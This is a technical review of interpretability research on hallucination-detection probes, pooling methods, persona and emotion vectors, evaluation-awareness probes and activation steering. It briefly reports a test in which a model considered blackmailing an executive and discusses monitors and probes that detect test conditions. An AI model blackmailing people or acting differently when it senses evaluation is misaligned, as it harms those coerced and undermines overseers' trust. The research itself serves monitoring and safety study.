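Entropy is computed from the model's output, and the model's activations might contain more information. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained a small neural network on the activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In a single training run, the network had an AUROC of 0.900 for first tokens and 0.716 for later ones. Later tokens are therefore easier to detect from activations than from entropy, but they are still clearly harder to detect than first tokens.

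Despite the 0.900 figure, first tokens are hard to find in practice because they are rare. Only 265 of the 10,985 tokens in the test set were first tokens, so a 10% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,070 false flags. The F1 for first tokens never exceeded 35 out of 100 across three models and five types of classifier.

### Mean and maximum pooling for factual errors

Maximum pooling should detect short errors better than mean pooling. In May 2026, Fujikawa and Sato compared the two using the detector described earlier, which computes 256 features at each token and pools each feature separately. They tested three models on four question datasets, and maximum pooling had a higher AUROC in all twelve combinations. The average gain was between 1.5 and 2.1 points, depending on the model.

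That advantage is small, considering that the mean-pooled probe in the Gemini experiments missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. It is small partly because the answers averaged only 6 to 35 tokens. A five-token error makes up a quarter of a 20-token answer, but 0.0005% of a million-token text.

Dilution also matters less when training and test texts have similar lengths. Suppose a feature is zero at every ordinary token and positive at an error. Averaging over n tokens divides the feature's total by n, but a larger classifier weight can compensate if n stays roughly the same. In the Gemini experiments, the test prompts were thousands of times longer than the training prompts, so no fixed weight could have worked for both.

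Fujikawa and Sato also tested long answers from Obeso and colleagues' dataset, with a median length of about 740 tokens. Maximum pooling led 0.783 to 0.759 on the 8-billion-parameter model and tied at 0.739 on the 70-billion-parameter one. One could reasonably have expected a larger gap, since a five-token error is only 0.7% of such an answer.

But in this test, an answer counts as hallucinated only if at least 10% of its checked entities are unsupported. An answer with three errors among 40 entities counts as factual, so a detector that correctly reacts to those errors is marked wrong. A mean is better suited to measuring how much of an answer is false, yet it still did not perform best. The test provides little evidence about finding a single error in 740 tokens.

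Fujikawa and Sato argue that the maximum does better because averaging weakens the training signal. If a feature is active at s of a response's T tokens, and the activation vectors at those tokens have equal length, the squared gradient is at least (T/s)² times as large with the maximum as with the average. This factor is 16 for five tokens in 20 and about 22,000 for five in 740. However, they trained with the Adam optimizer, which should remove much of the difference because it rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients. The measured gap also didn't grow consistently with response length.

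The order of operations mattered more. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled raw activations first and computed features afterwards, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve pairs. A raw maximum takes the largest value of each of thousands of coordinates, often from different tokens, so the result may not resemble any activation the model produced. On trivia with the largest model, computing features first raised the maximum's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.937 and left the mean's almost unchanged.

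On long answers, a probe that used only the last token did much worse than either pooling rule. Its AUROC was 0.623 on the smaller model and 0.633 on the larger one, at least 10 points below mean pooling. For answers of this length, a developer gains more from using all the tokens than from choosing the best way to pool them.

### Token-level detectors in 2026

Recent detectors improve on a plain probe by using two further kinds of information, namely the source documents and the scores of neighboring tokens.

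Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) use both in *CORTEX*. They run the same answer through an open model twice, once with the source documents and once without, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The documents should change the activations consistently at supported tokens and have a weaker or less consistent effect at invented ones.

This comparison alone can raise false alarms when an answer builds on something it has already said. A later token may depend on the documents only through an earlier sentence, so adding the documents changes it little. The detector therefore computes a second quantity,

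c_i = Δh_i − Σ_{j<i} α_ij Δh_j,

where Δh_i is the change at token i and α_ij is the attention that token i pays to the earlier answer token j. A classifier receives both Δh_i and c_i. Its scores then go through a smoothing step, which assumes that each token has a 99.3% chance of sharing its neighbor's label.

The comparison alone had a token AUROC of 0.907 on RAGTruth's question-answering portion, using activations from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding c_i raised this to 0.916, and smoothing raised it to 0.937.

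Itkin's detector uses no activations. It computes 33 numbers for each word, including whether the word appears in the source, whether the source supports the sentence, and how improbable the word is under a small outside model. With these numbers, a classifier that looks at each word separately has an AUROC of 0.730, and a recurrent network that reads the whole sequence in both directions reaches 0.840. With the words in random order, the network reaches 0.791, so word order accounts for nearly half of the gain. This fits the finding about first tokens, because the network can carry evidence from the start of an error to the words that follow.

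Smoothing and reading in both directions require later text, so a live monitor can't fully use either. Itkin's network drops to 0.802 when it reads only forward.

Token-level scores also reward a detector for flagging the rest of a span it has already found. A detector that flagged only the first word of every span in RAGTruth would find every error but have a token recall of only 11%. In the Qwen test, smoothing raised Furumai and colleagues' token AUROC by 2.2 points but their whole-answer AUROC by only 0.7 points. Much of smoothing's benefit may therefore come from matching the annotators' span boundaries.

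To detect mistakes in reasoning, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate language models to score each token of a math solution (*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*). Four other models labeled the training data by marking passages they judged wrong. The table summarizes the results, which aren't directly comparable because the tests differ.

| Detector | Input | Test | Token-level result |
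| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Furumai and colleagues | Activations with and without documents | RAGTruth questions | AUROC 0.924 to 0.937 |
| Itkin | Text and outside models | All RAGTruth tasks | AUROC 0.840 |
| Gupta and Buscaldi | Activations of a 1.7B model | Short factual questions | AUROC 0.900 (first token), 0.716 (later) |
| Min and colleagues | Text, through a fine-tuned model | Math problems | F1 60 to 69 |

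The math detectors range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Size hardly affects how well they mark errors, but larger detectors raise fewer false alarms. On correct solutions, the smallest detector flags 5% to 11% of tokens and the largest flags 1% to 4%. GPT-5 and o3 provided the reference labels, so these scores measure agreement with those two stronger models.

Studies disagree on whether a plain probe can find hallucinated tokens. Itkin trained linear probes on the activations of two models that wrote RAGTruth answers, got AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.57, and concluded that a model's activations don't reliably show when it is hallucinating. But one of Furumai and colleagues' baselines, a probe of activations from a single reading, reached 0.88 on RAGTruth questions, and Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.87 on false entities. The higher scores came from newer models, and Furumai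 and colleagues used only one of RAGTruth's three tasks. Nobody has isolated the cause of the difference, but Itkin's low scores seem to reflect the setup more than a general limit of activations.

All of these scores may overstate how well detection works on today's best models. The newest models in RAGTruth are GPT-4 and its contemporaries. When Itkin held out one model's answers during training, GPT-4's errors were the hardest to detect, at 0.781 compared with 0.829 for Llama-2-70B. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, probes also did worse on answers from larger models.

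### Errors without a wrong token

An answer about a drug might list the dose and side effects correctly but leave out a dangerous interaction. A token-level detector has nothing to highlight because every token is accurate, but a response-level label can mark the answer as incomplete.

Contradictions between distant sentences are less clear-cut. If an answer gives 1912 as the year a company opened and later gives 1921, each date may look plausible on its own. But because of causal attention, the activation at the second date can reflect the conflict with the first. A detector could therefore flag the second date even if the first was the mistake.

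Obeso and colleagues found a similar problem in their data, false relationships between real things. One annotated span reads "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy and the year both exist, but the claim that connects them may be false. Such errors can still be located, but in a clause rather than a name, and the annotator often marked the whole phrase. About a tenth of the spans were longer than 13 tokens, and many of the longest were of this kind.

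Most token-level benchmarks can't measure omissions, because their annotators can only mark words that are present. Itkin's detector does worst on summaries, with an AUROC of 0.760 compared with 0.887 on questions, and Itkin partly blames subtle omissions. But RAGTruth's labels don't mark omissions, so failing to detect one can't directly lower the score. Distortions of the source are a better explanation.

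Min and colleagues dropped some of the most relevant cases from training, namely math solutions with a wrong final answer in which the labeling models found no wrong passage. Their test set contains only solutions with marked errors and solutions that are correct throughout, so it excludes these cases too. The F1 of 60 to 69 therefore applies only to errors that a strong model could locate.

Furumai and colleagues compare the two levels most directly. They scored each answer by its highest token score and compared the results with those of detectors trained on labels for whole answers. Their method had the best token-level AUROC in all six combinations of dataset and model, but the best answer-level AUROC in only two. They suggest that judging a whole answer may require global signals that no single token provides.

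The four losses are doubtful evidence that some errors can't be detected from any single token. In three of them, the winner was RAGLens, which according to Fujikawa and Sato also takes maxima over token features, so it judges an answer from individual tokens. But RAGLens learns from answer-level labels which features matter, so the comparison is better evidence for training on the label that a developer wants to predict.

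## Building a direction from one position or from an average

Marking the tokens that make a reply optimistic or sycophantic is much harder than marking the digit that makes a date wrong, so developers usually do without token labels for such traits. Instead, they have a model write some replies that show the trait and some that don't, reduce each reply to a single vector, and take the difference between the two groups' means as the trait's direction. The tokens they use to compute each vector affect what the direction represents.

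### Three versions of the recipe

At a given layer, the direction is

v = (mean of a_i over texts with the trait) − (mean of a_i over texts without it),

where a_i is the vector for text i. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, list three choices for a_i: the activation at the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt's tokens, or the average over the response's tokens.

Researchers built directions for seven traits that might matter in an AI tutor, including optimism, sycophancy and humor. For each trait, the model answered 20 questions, both under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. The researchers kept a reply only if a judge model gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. They computed all three versions of each direction but used only the response averages, so their results don't show which version works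 best.

The two prompt versions can only reflect differences between prompts, because causal attention keeps the response from affecting earlier activations. If both sets of replies come from identical prompts, these versions give a difference of exactly zero. Averaging over the prompt also includes the words of the instruction, so a direction for optimism will partly be a direction for the word "optimistic". The last prompt token can carry the instruction's meaning without being one of its words, and the model computes the first token of the reply from that token's activation. A response average measures the behavior as it happens, along with anything else that changes with it, such as vocabulary.

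### What averaging cancels

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, one for optimism and one for wording. The first is 1 at every token of an optimistic reply and 0 at every token of a neutral one. The second is +3 or −3 with equal chance at each token, whatever the tone of the reply.

One token from each reply might give (1, 3) and (0, −3). Their difference, (1, 6), mostly reflects wording. If we instead average over 100 tokens from each reply, the positive and negative wording values largely cancel. The wording coordinate of the difference then has a standard deviation of only 0.42, while the optimism coordinate is still 1.

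Now suppose the optimistic reply is neutral except for one cheerful remark of four tokens. Averaging over 100 tokens shrinks the reply's optimism coordinate to 0.04, so the difference between the two replies again mostly reflects wording. A developer can compensate by collecting more pairs of replies, since averaging over 1,000 pairs shrinks the wording error by a factor of about 32. The table gives the cosine similarity between v and the true optimism axis, with the wording error at one standard deviation.

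| Direction built from | Cosine, 1 pair | Cosine, 1,000 pairs | Optimism coordinate of v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token that carries the trait | 0.23 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Average of 100 tokens, all with the trait | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Average of 100 tokens, 4 with the trait | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

With enough replies, even the four-token remark gives nearly the right direction, but the vector is about 25 times shorter. The length matters when a developer steers by adding a fixed multiple of v. Wu and Henriksson add or subtract 2v for every trait and model without rescaling, so their comparisons between traits and models may partly reflect differences in vector length.

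Averaging only cancels wording that is uncorrelated with the trait. If optimistic replies always end in an exclamation mark, averaging more of them won't remove the exclamation mark from the direction. Bhalla and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing the replies that human raters chose and rejected in a safety dataset. They averaged each sparse-autoencoder feature over each reply and subtracted one group's values from the other's. A feature for "transition words and phrases" differed more between the groups (0.063) than one for violent or aggressive behavior (0.044). Rejected replies were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38, and the difference in transition words was closely related to length.

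### Character traits, read before the reply

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits. Lambert (2026) explains the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model turns a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, into pairs of system prompts (instructions that apply to a whole conversation). One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The target model answers questions under both prompts, and the persona vector is the difference between the response averages under the encouraging and discouraging prompts.

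To forecast how strongly an upcoming reply will show the trait, a monitor then reads this vector at a single position, the last token P of the prompt:

s = v·h_P / ‖v‖.

A high score suggests the reply will show the trait strongly, so the monitor can flag it before the model writes anything.

Last-token directions did badly when researchers read them at other tokens, but a direction built from response averages will probably have less trouble at the last prompt token. Averaging over many tokens keeps what they have in common and drops most of what is specific to any one position. The last prompt token also has to carry the information the model needs to start its reply. If activations at that token differ from response activations by a constant offset, every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking of prompts doesn't change, but a threshold chosen on response averages could still be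 badly wrong.

The forecast is also limited to what the model can infer from the prompt, so it may miss a reply that turns flattering only after several paragraphs. If some test prompts openly tell the model to flatter the user, a high correlation may only show that the score detects the instruction. Ordinary conversations without such instructions are a harder test.

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, used the same method but measured the vectors at every token as four models reasoned through multiple-choice exam questions. Their eight vectors represented styles of problem solving, including an "interpreter" that restates the question, an "explorer" that tries out ideas and an "arbiter" that commits to an answer. On average, the interpreter vector was strongest at the start and the arbiter at the end, with the explorer and a "solver"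 active in between, an order that a single average over the response would have hidden.

It's less clear that the vectors measure what their names suggest. A language model labeled each paragraph with the style it showed, and Herrmann and colleagues checked how highly the vectors ranked that style. On two of the four models, the vectors did worse than a fixed ranking of the styles from most to least common. On one of these, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they did barely better than a random order. The search for the best steering layer had picked layer 0 for that model, and activations that early carry little context. If the researchers read the vectors at the same layer, this could explain the poor match.

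Readings from the persona vectors were not clearly better than readings from eight random directions at predicting whether the model's final answer was correct, so the predictive information isn't specific to the personas. In one model, the strongest predictor was a reading at a single position, the last token. When the "monitor" vector, which represents checking one's own progress, was still active there, the answer tended to be wrong.

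Steering based on these patterns raised accuracy on three models by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points and lowered it on the fourth by 14.5. With 504 questions per model, only the drop is clearly larger than chance variation.

### Emotions that come and go

A persona vector doesn't show whether the model keeps a trait active throughout a reply or only at certain moments. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated this for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that way.

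To build a direction for each emotion, one study averaged each story's activations from the 50th token on, because the emotion should be apparent by then. It then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. Finally, it removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, though its overall findings held without this step.

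Every token after the 50th counted equally toward the average, but the resulting vectors were generally most active where the text expressed the emotion or gave a reason to infer it, even in the stories used to build the vectors.

The same thing happened in conversations. The "calm" vector was inactive during an excited user's message full of exclamation marks and became active during the assistant's measured reply. In a test where the model considered blackmailing an executive, the "desperate" vector was highly active while the model reasoned about its options, then became less active when the model answered a friendly email.

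These readings depend on more than the nearest words. In two prompts that differ by one digit, a user reports taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, says they feel great, and asks for help getting more. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, with a sharp peak just before the reply. The user claims to feel great in both prompts, so the vector can't simply be tracking the emotion they express.

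Context can also carry over to later words, though weakly. In another pair, a user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately and then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" vector stayed slightly higher in the "really good" version through most of the shared text, and the gap became much larger just before the reply.

If the vectors only reflect the emotion relevant at each moment, the model needs another way to keep track of who feels what. Attention can do this by retrieving information from earlier tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short scenarios in which two people feel different emotions. When the text later referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in later layers, while the other person's stayed low.

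In dialogues where the user and the assistant had different emotions, the researchers built one set of directions for the assistant's emotion from the assistant's turns and another from the user's turns. The two sets were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarity close to zero. The set from the assistant's turns closely matched directions for the user's emotion built from the user's turns, so both seem to represent the emotion of whoever is speaking. Averaging over the prompt to find the assistant's mood would therefore give a very different vector from averaging over the response.

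### Does the token before the reply predict the reply?

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the tone a helpful reply would take. In one, a user has just put their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The model wrote a 20-token reply to each prompt. Emotion readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, had a correlation of 0.87 with the average readings over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

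This supports the idea behind persona-vector forecasts, that a direction built from averages can be informative at the last prompt token. But eight prompts is a small sample, and 20 tokens is only a sentence or two. Both sets of readings also came from the same vectors, so the test shows that the reading at the colon predicts later readings of these vectors, but not how well it predicts the tone a reader would notice, especially several paragraphs into a long answer.

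The researchers also searched for a direction that records a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion matters at that moment. They generated dialogues that open by describing how a character feels. The character then expresses the emotion, hides it, or does something unrelated to it. A classifier used activations from the character's turns to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt. It was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion, 76% when the character hid it, and 39% when the conversation was about a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for random guessing.

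The classifier did poorly on ordinary documents, so those numbers may not show that the model maintains an emotional state. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and its readings were very low overall. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. A simpler explanation is that the classifier may have detected the opening description, which attention could carry to later tokens if it stayed in the context. That could produce these accuracies even if the model had no lasting emotional state.

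One failed search doesn't rule out a persistent state. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if there is one, the model may represent it nonlinearly or leave it implicit in the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens.

A response average can't show whether a trait is weakly active throughout or strongly active in places. As with the two rude replies, both patterns can have the same average, and the difference-of-means recipe would then give the same vector. To tell them apart, researchers have to check individual tokens, especially ones where the trait has no bearing on what comes next. A "sycophancy vector" built from response averages is therefore no evidence that the model is in a sycophantic state from the first token to the last. Steering with that vector at every token may also keep the trait active where it would normally be inactive.

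Vectors that are active only at certain moments can still affect behavior. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector at the tokens describing an activity, the model's preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

### Features trained to stay steady

Another approach is to look for directions that stay active from token to token. The *temporal sparse autoencoder*, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in November 2025, learns such features through an extra term in its training loss.

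Each training batch contains pairs of neighboring tokens from N texts. Let z_i be the values of the steady features at one token of text i, and z′_i their values at the token before. The added loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i ln [ exp(cos(z_i, z′_i)) / Σ_j exp(cos(z_i, z′_j)) ],

plus a matching term with the two tokens' roles reversed. Here cos is cosine similarity. The loss falls when a token's features resemble those of its neighbor more than those of tokens in other texts.

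Without the comparison with other texts, features could become perfectly steady by never changing. In a batch of two texts, if each token has a similarity of 0.9 to its neighbor and 0.2 to the token from the other text, the loss is 0.40. Features that never change have a similarity of 1 to everything, which gives a higher loss of 0.69. When Bhalla and colleagues penalized only differences between neighbors in a small model, the features carried less information about a text's topic and were also less steady.

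Besides topic, the steady features capture which passage a token belongs to. Increasing the distance between the paired tokens strengthened this information but weakened information about grammar. When the researchers compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of its immediate neighbor, accuracy at identifying which exam question a token came from rose by 11 points, accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10 points, and topic accuracy hardly changed.

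The new loss mainly separates steady features from fast-changing ones, and doesn't make the dictionary as a whole much steadier. Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest jump each active feature makes between neighboring tokens, relative to how much the activation itself changes. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this averaged 0.10 for the steady features and 0.15 for the rest. The average over the full dictionary was 0.13, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for the two ordinary autoencoders they tested.

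These features are better evidence of lasting information than a response average is. The autoencoder computes its features from each activation separately, so a feature can stay on only if something in each activation supports it. When the researchers joined unrelated texts together, most of the steady features switched at the boundaries, but some stayed active into the next text, which they take as a sign that the model retains earlier context. Still, training favored whatever is steady, such as a topic, so these results don't show that traits like sycophancy are steady too.

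Steady features also worked better for steering. Bhalla and colleagues tested 30 features per dictionary in Gemma 2 at strengths from 10 to 15,000, and had a language model judge whether each output contained the intended concept and was coherent. Steady features gave a better tradeoff between the two than ordinary features, including those from the best public dictionary for the same model. At high strengths, ordinary features often made the model repeat a single token.

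Their explanation is that steering usually keeps a feature active over a whole text, which is normal for a topic feature but not for one that marks a single word. That's plausible, but the comparison may favor the steady features because the judge scored each output against the description of the feature used. The public dictionary has more specific features, and a narrow description is harder to match than a broad one like "scientific text".

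### When a direction is unreliable

Steering requires a strength as well as a direction, and researchers sometimes measure the two on different tokens. In its steering experiments, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* takes the direction from the last token of 16 pairs of prompts, then scales it to the typical size of an activation, measured over all positions. Those positions include padding, the filler tokens that make texts in a batch equally long, so the strength depends partly on how much padding the batch contained. The paper lists this as a limitation.

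The term "typical size" is also ambiguous. The main text defines it as the length of the average activation, while an appendix describes it as the average of the activations' lengths. In the optimism example, the activations (1, 3) and (1, −3) each have a length of 3.16, but their average, (1, 0), has a length of 1. The same nominal strength could therefore be about three times as large under one definition as under the other.

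Strengths from different papers are even harder to compare. For Sofroniew and colleagues, a strength of 0.5 means half the average length of an activation, while for Wu and Henriksson, a strength of 2 means twice the difference between the two groups' averages.

Reading a direction on different tokens can reverse its sign. This happened in Nemotron3-49B, whose last-token reading was close to chance in most layers. When averaged over all the prompt's tokens, the evaluation-awareness score had an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and later layers, so it usually ranked real prompts above test prompts. Flipping the sign would raise the AUROC to about 0.7, but this wouldn't be a reliable fix, because the sign that worked on two other benchmarks was wrong for this test.

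Steering along a direction can also affect much more than the trait it is named for. When Wu and Henriksson steered a 4-billion-parameter model toward the opposite of each of their seven traits, its answers to school exam questions got worse every time. Steering toward "factual" and "serious" was among the most harmful, and for many traits, steering either way made the answers worse. They conclude that the vectors often disturb the model generally rather than control its style. The steering strength of 2 may have been too high for this model, the smallest they tested, since the same strength had no statistically significant effect on a 32-billion-parameter model.

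Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied how often steering with a difference of means backfires. They tested an older 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. On average, steering raised the score of the intended answer relative to the other one, but lowered this relative score for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behavior.

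Two measurements of the activations predicted which behaviors would be easy to steer. The first is *directional agreement*. Each training example gives a difference between the activations for its two answers, and agreement is high when these differences point in nearly the same direction as their average. The second is the distance between the two sets of activations along the steering direction, relative to the spread within each set. Both use only the training activations, so a developer can check them before steering.

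Noise is one possible cause of low agreement. In the optimism example, single-token differences such as (1, 6) and (1, −6) agree poorly with their average, (1, 0), even though that average is exactly right. Averaging over more examples would remove this noise. But with 200 to 500 examples, Braun and colleagues got almost the same vector from each new sample, with cosine similarities above 0.99, so noise in the training examples can't explain much of the failure.

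*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviors poorly. This would explain why adding the same vector has the intended effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others, though the evidence comes from correlations in one model.

Braun and colleagues also compared vectors built from the answer token or from the last token of the prompt, with various instructions and examples added. Vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, but they steered about equally well. Each answer was a single token, so these results don't show how either position would compare with an average over a long response.

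Nearly unrelated vectors could have similar effects if they share a small useful part. Two vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the same useful direction, and nothing else in common, have a similarity of only 0.07 with each other. Successful steering is weak evidence that a vector is the model's own direction for a behavior, because most of the vector may be unrelated to that behavior.

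## How many tokens a steering intervention needs

After finding a steering direction that works, a developer has to decide at which tokens to add it. The usual choices are the last prompt token, every prompt token, every token the model generates, every token in both the prompt and the response, or a few selected tokens. Even steering only the last prompt token can affect a long response, because attention can carry information from that position to every later one.

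### How much steering each position tolerates

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model toward 100 concepts, such as C++ syntax. They added a difference-of-means vector scaled by λ, and for each choice of tokens to steer, they looked for the smallest λ at which most replies began to turn into nonsense or repetition.

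| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

These are breaking points, so the usable strengths are lower. The breaking point for steering the last prompt token is 10 to 16 times the one for steering the whole prompt.

The total amount added doesn't explain the pattern. With a 20-token prompt and a 32-token reply, Gemma's breaking point is a total of 50 when steering only the last prompt token, 100 for the whole prompt, about 1,600 for the output, and about 156 for the prompt and output together. Steering the prompt as well as the output lowers the limit per token from 50 to 3.

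The prompt therefore seems to be the fragile part, probably because the model needs an intact copy of the question. If a developer steers only the last prompt token or the output, attention can still retrieve the question from the rest of the prompt, but steering every prompt token alters the whole prompt.

The figure for output tokens may be too high, because the experiment stopped each reply at 32 tokens and damage could build up in a longer one. The table also doesn't show how much steering each position needs. A single token may tolerate a strength of 50 but also need most of that strength.

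### Imitating an added prompt token

Developers can also control a model by adding an instruction to the prompt, which changes the context once, with no further intervention. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether steering a single token could work the same way. They began with one attention head, which computes one weighted average within a layer.

Each earlier token j supplies a key k_j and a value v_j, both computed from its activation. The current token supplies a query q. The head's output is

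o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, a_j = exp(q·k_j/√d),

where d is the length of a key. Adding a prompt token p adds one term to the top of the fraction and one to the bottom. To get the same output without p, the developer changes the activation of the last prompt token, n, so that its new weight and value are

a′ = a_n + a_p, v′ = (a_n v_n + a_p v_p) / (a_n + a_p).

The changed token then contributes exactly what the two tokens would have contributed together.

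Suppose the rest of the prompt has a total weight of 6 and an average value of 1. The last token has weight 1 and value 0, and the added token would have weight 3 and value 4. With the added token, the output is (6 + 0 + 12)/10, or 1.8. Steering the last token to weight 4 and value 3 instead gives (6 + 12)/10, which is also 1.8.

The key and the value come from the same activation, so the developer needs a direction that changes the token's attention weight without changing its value. Such directions are usually easy to find, because a value has far fewer dimensions than an activation.

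The match is exact for one query, but each later token has its own query. Suppose the next query would give the added token a weight of 1 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged. The prompted output is now (6 + 0 + 4)/8, or 1.25, while the steered output is still 1.8. Zhu and Zhu prove that the match stays exact under any change to the query that is perpendicular to two particular directions, and that for other changes the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from this set. Longer prompts add more directions that the change must be perpendicular to. Steering more tokens with the same vector does too, so it can make the imitation worse.

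All of this assumes fixed states, meaning that steering changes only the chosen token's key and value at one layer. In a real model, the change also alters the queries, keys and values in every later layer. Each layer also has many heads, and one vector may not work for all of them. The proof omits normalization and the encoding of token positions, but measured errors in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, which has both, followed the predicted pattern.

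The theorem is therefore a reason to try brief steering, but it doesn't prove that brief steering works. The vector it constructs also depends on the prompt, so Zhu and Zhu went back to a difference of means for their practical tests. They call the two kinds of vector highly correlated in the main text, but in an appendix they describe only partial alignment, for one behavior in one model.

A second result concerns strength. Adding λ times a vector at many tokens has roughly the same effect on a head as adding β times the vector at one of them, if

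β = λ × (total attention weight on the steered tokens) / (attention weight on the one token).

Steering a single token requires a strength of 12.8 to match steering 128 tokens at strength 0.1 if the attention head weights them all equally, but only 1.37 if the chosen token gets ten times the weight of each of the others. Of the strengths tested on 100 examples, the predicted β gave the smallest average mismatch with the attention output of full steering. However, matching that output may also reproduce the side effects of full steering, so β isn't necessarily the best strength to use.

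### Stopping after one or five tokens

*Prefix Steering* starts at the last prompt token and continues for a fixed number of tokens. A length of one covers only the last prompt token, and a length of five also covers the first four tokens of the response. Zhu and Zhu compared both lengths with full steering, which continues to the end of the response, and with a written instruction.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion, each on five tasks. The direction was applied in two ways. One adds the direction to the activation, and the other rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the direction without changing the activation's length.

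| Task | What the response has to do | Test of general ability | Steering compared with a written instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Give no real help with a harmful request | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Steering gives stronger control |
| Sentiment | Be clearly positive, given a negative input | MMLU-Pro | The instruction works well |
| Politeness | Be courteous, given an impolite input | MMLU-Pro | The instruction works well |
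| Boxed answer | End with the answer in a LaTeX box | MATH-500 (math problems) | The instruction works well |
| Plain answer | End with the answer in plain text | MATH-500 | Steering gives stronger control |

Across these tasks, steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of full steering's control and preserved more of the model's accuracy. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one but reduced accuracy more. Full steering gave the strongest control in some cases, so the advantage of steering a short prefix is how it balances control and accuracy.

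This result depends partly on how Zhu and Zhu chose the steering strengths. They picked the setting that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on 50 tuning examples. A setting that lowered exam accuracy from 60% to 48% could therefore still qualify. For simple addition, they tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation. Full steering might work best at a strength they skipped, such as 0.3, so a finer search could narrow the gap.

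Steering can also fade out gradually instead of stopping abruptly. Zhu and Zhu tested linear and exponential decay on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, along with two methods that adjust the strength at each token. One of these two measures how much steering would change the next-token probabilities, and steers weakly where the change would be small. Several of the four methods gave more control than steering only a short prefix, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

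The most surprising result is that, in the two formatting tasks, steering at the start still affected how the model wrote its last line, even though the model had up to 4,096 tokens to reason and answer. Zhu and Zhu built the direction from 50 math problems, each with and without the format instruction, by taking the difference at the last prompt token. They then tested it on 400 other problems. The plain-text version is the harder test because these models seem to box their answers by default, which the steering has to overcome.

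### What carries the effect forward

Zhu and Zhu leave two explanations open. Steering might put the model into a lasting internal state that shapes everything it writes afterwards, or it might change only the first few words, which then act as context for the rest. After one steered token, for example, the OLMo model began its reply to a request for drug synthesis steps with "Sorry". A response that begins this way will probably continue as a refusal whether or not the model is in a lasting internal state.

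An experiment can separate the two by exchanging the text and the internal state. The developer runs the model with and without one-token steering, keeps the first part of each response, and lets the model finish them under four conditions.

| First part of the response | Last prompt token | What it means if the behavior appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the steered run | Steered | Steering works as usual |
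| From the steered run | Unsteered | The written text is enough |
| From the unsteered run | Steered | The internal state is enough |
| From the unsteered run | Unsteered | The model does this anyway |

In the second condition, the model recomputes all its activations from the text, so the words are all that remains of the steering. The third condition is the most informative for formatting. If the developer copies the unsteered reasoning up to the last line and the model still writes its answer in the steered format, the words can't be the cause. Blocking attention to the steered token at that point would then show whether the model reads the change directly from that token or through the tokens in between.

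Each explanation could be right for different behaviors. The text could plausibly carry refusal forward, but it is less likely to carry the format of a final answer unless the model mentions that format early in its reasoning.

### Steering just before the verb

A study of verb tense is less favorable to early steering. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (September 2025), Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model toward a chosen tense (past, present or future) or aspect (such as "is driving" versus "has driven").

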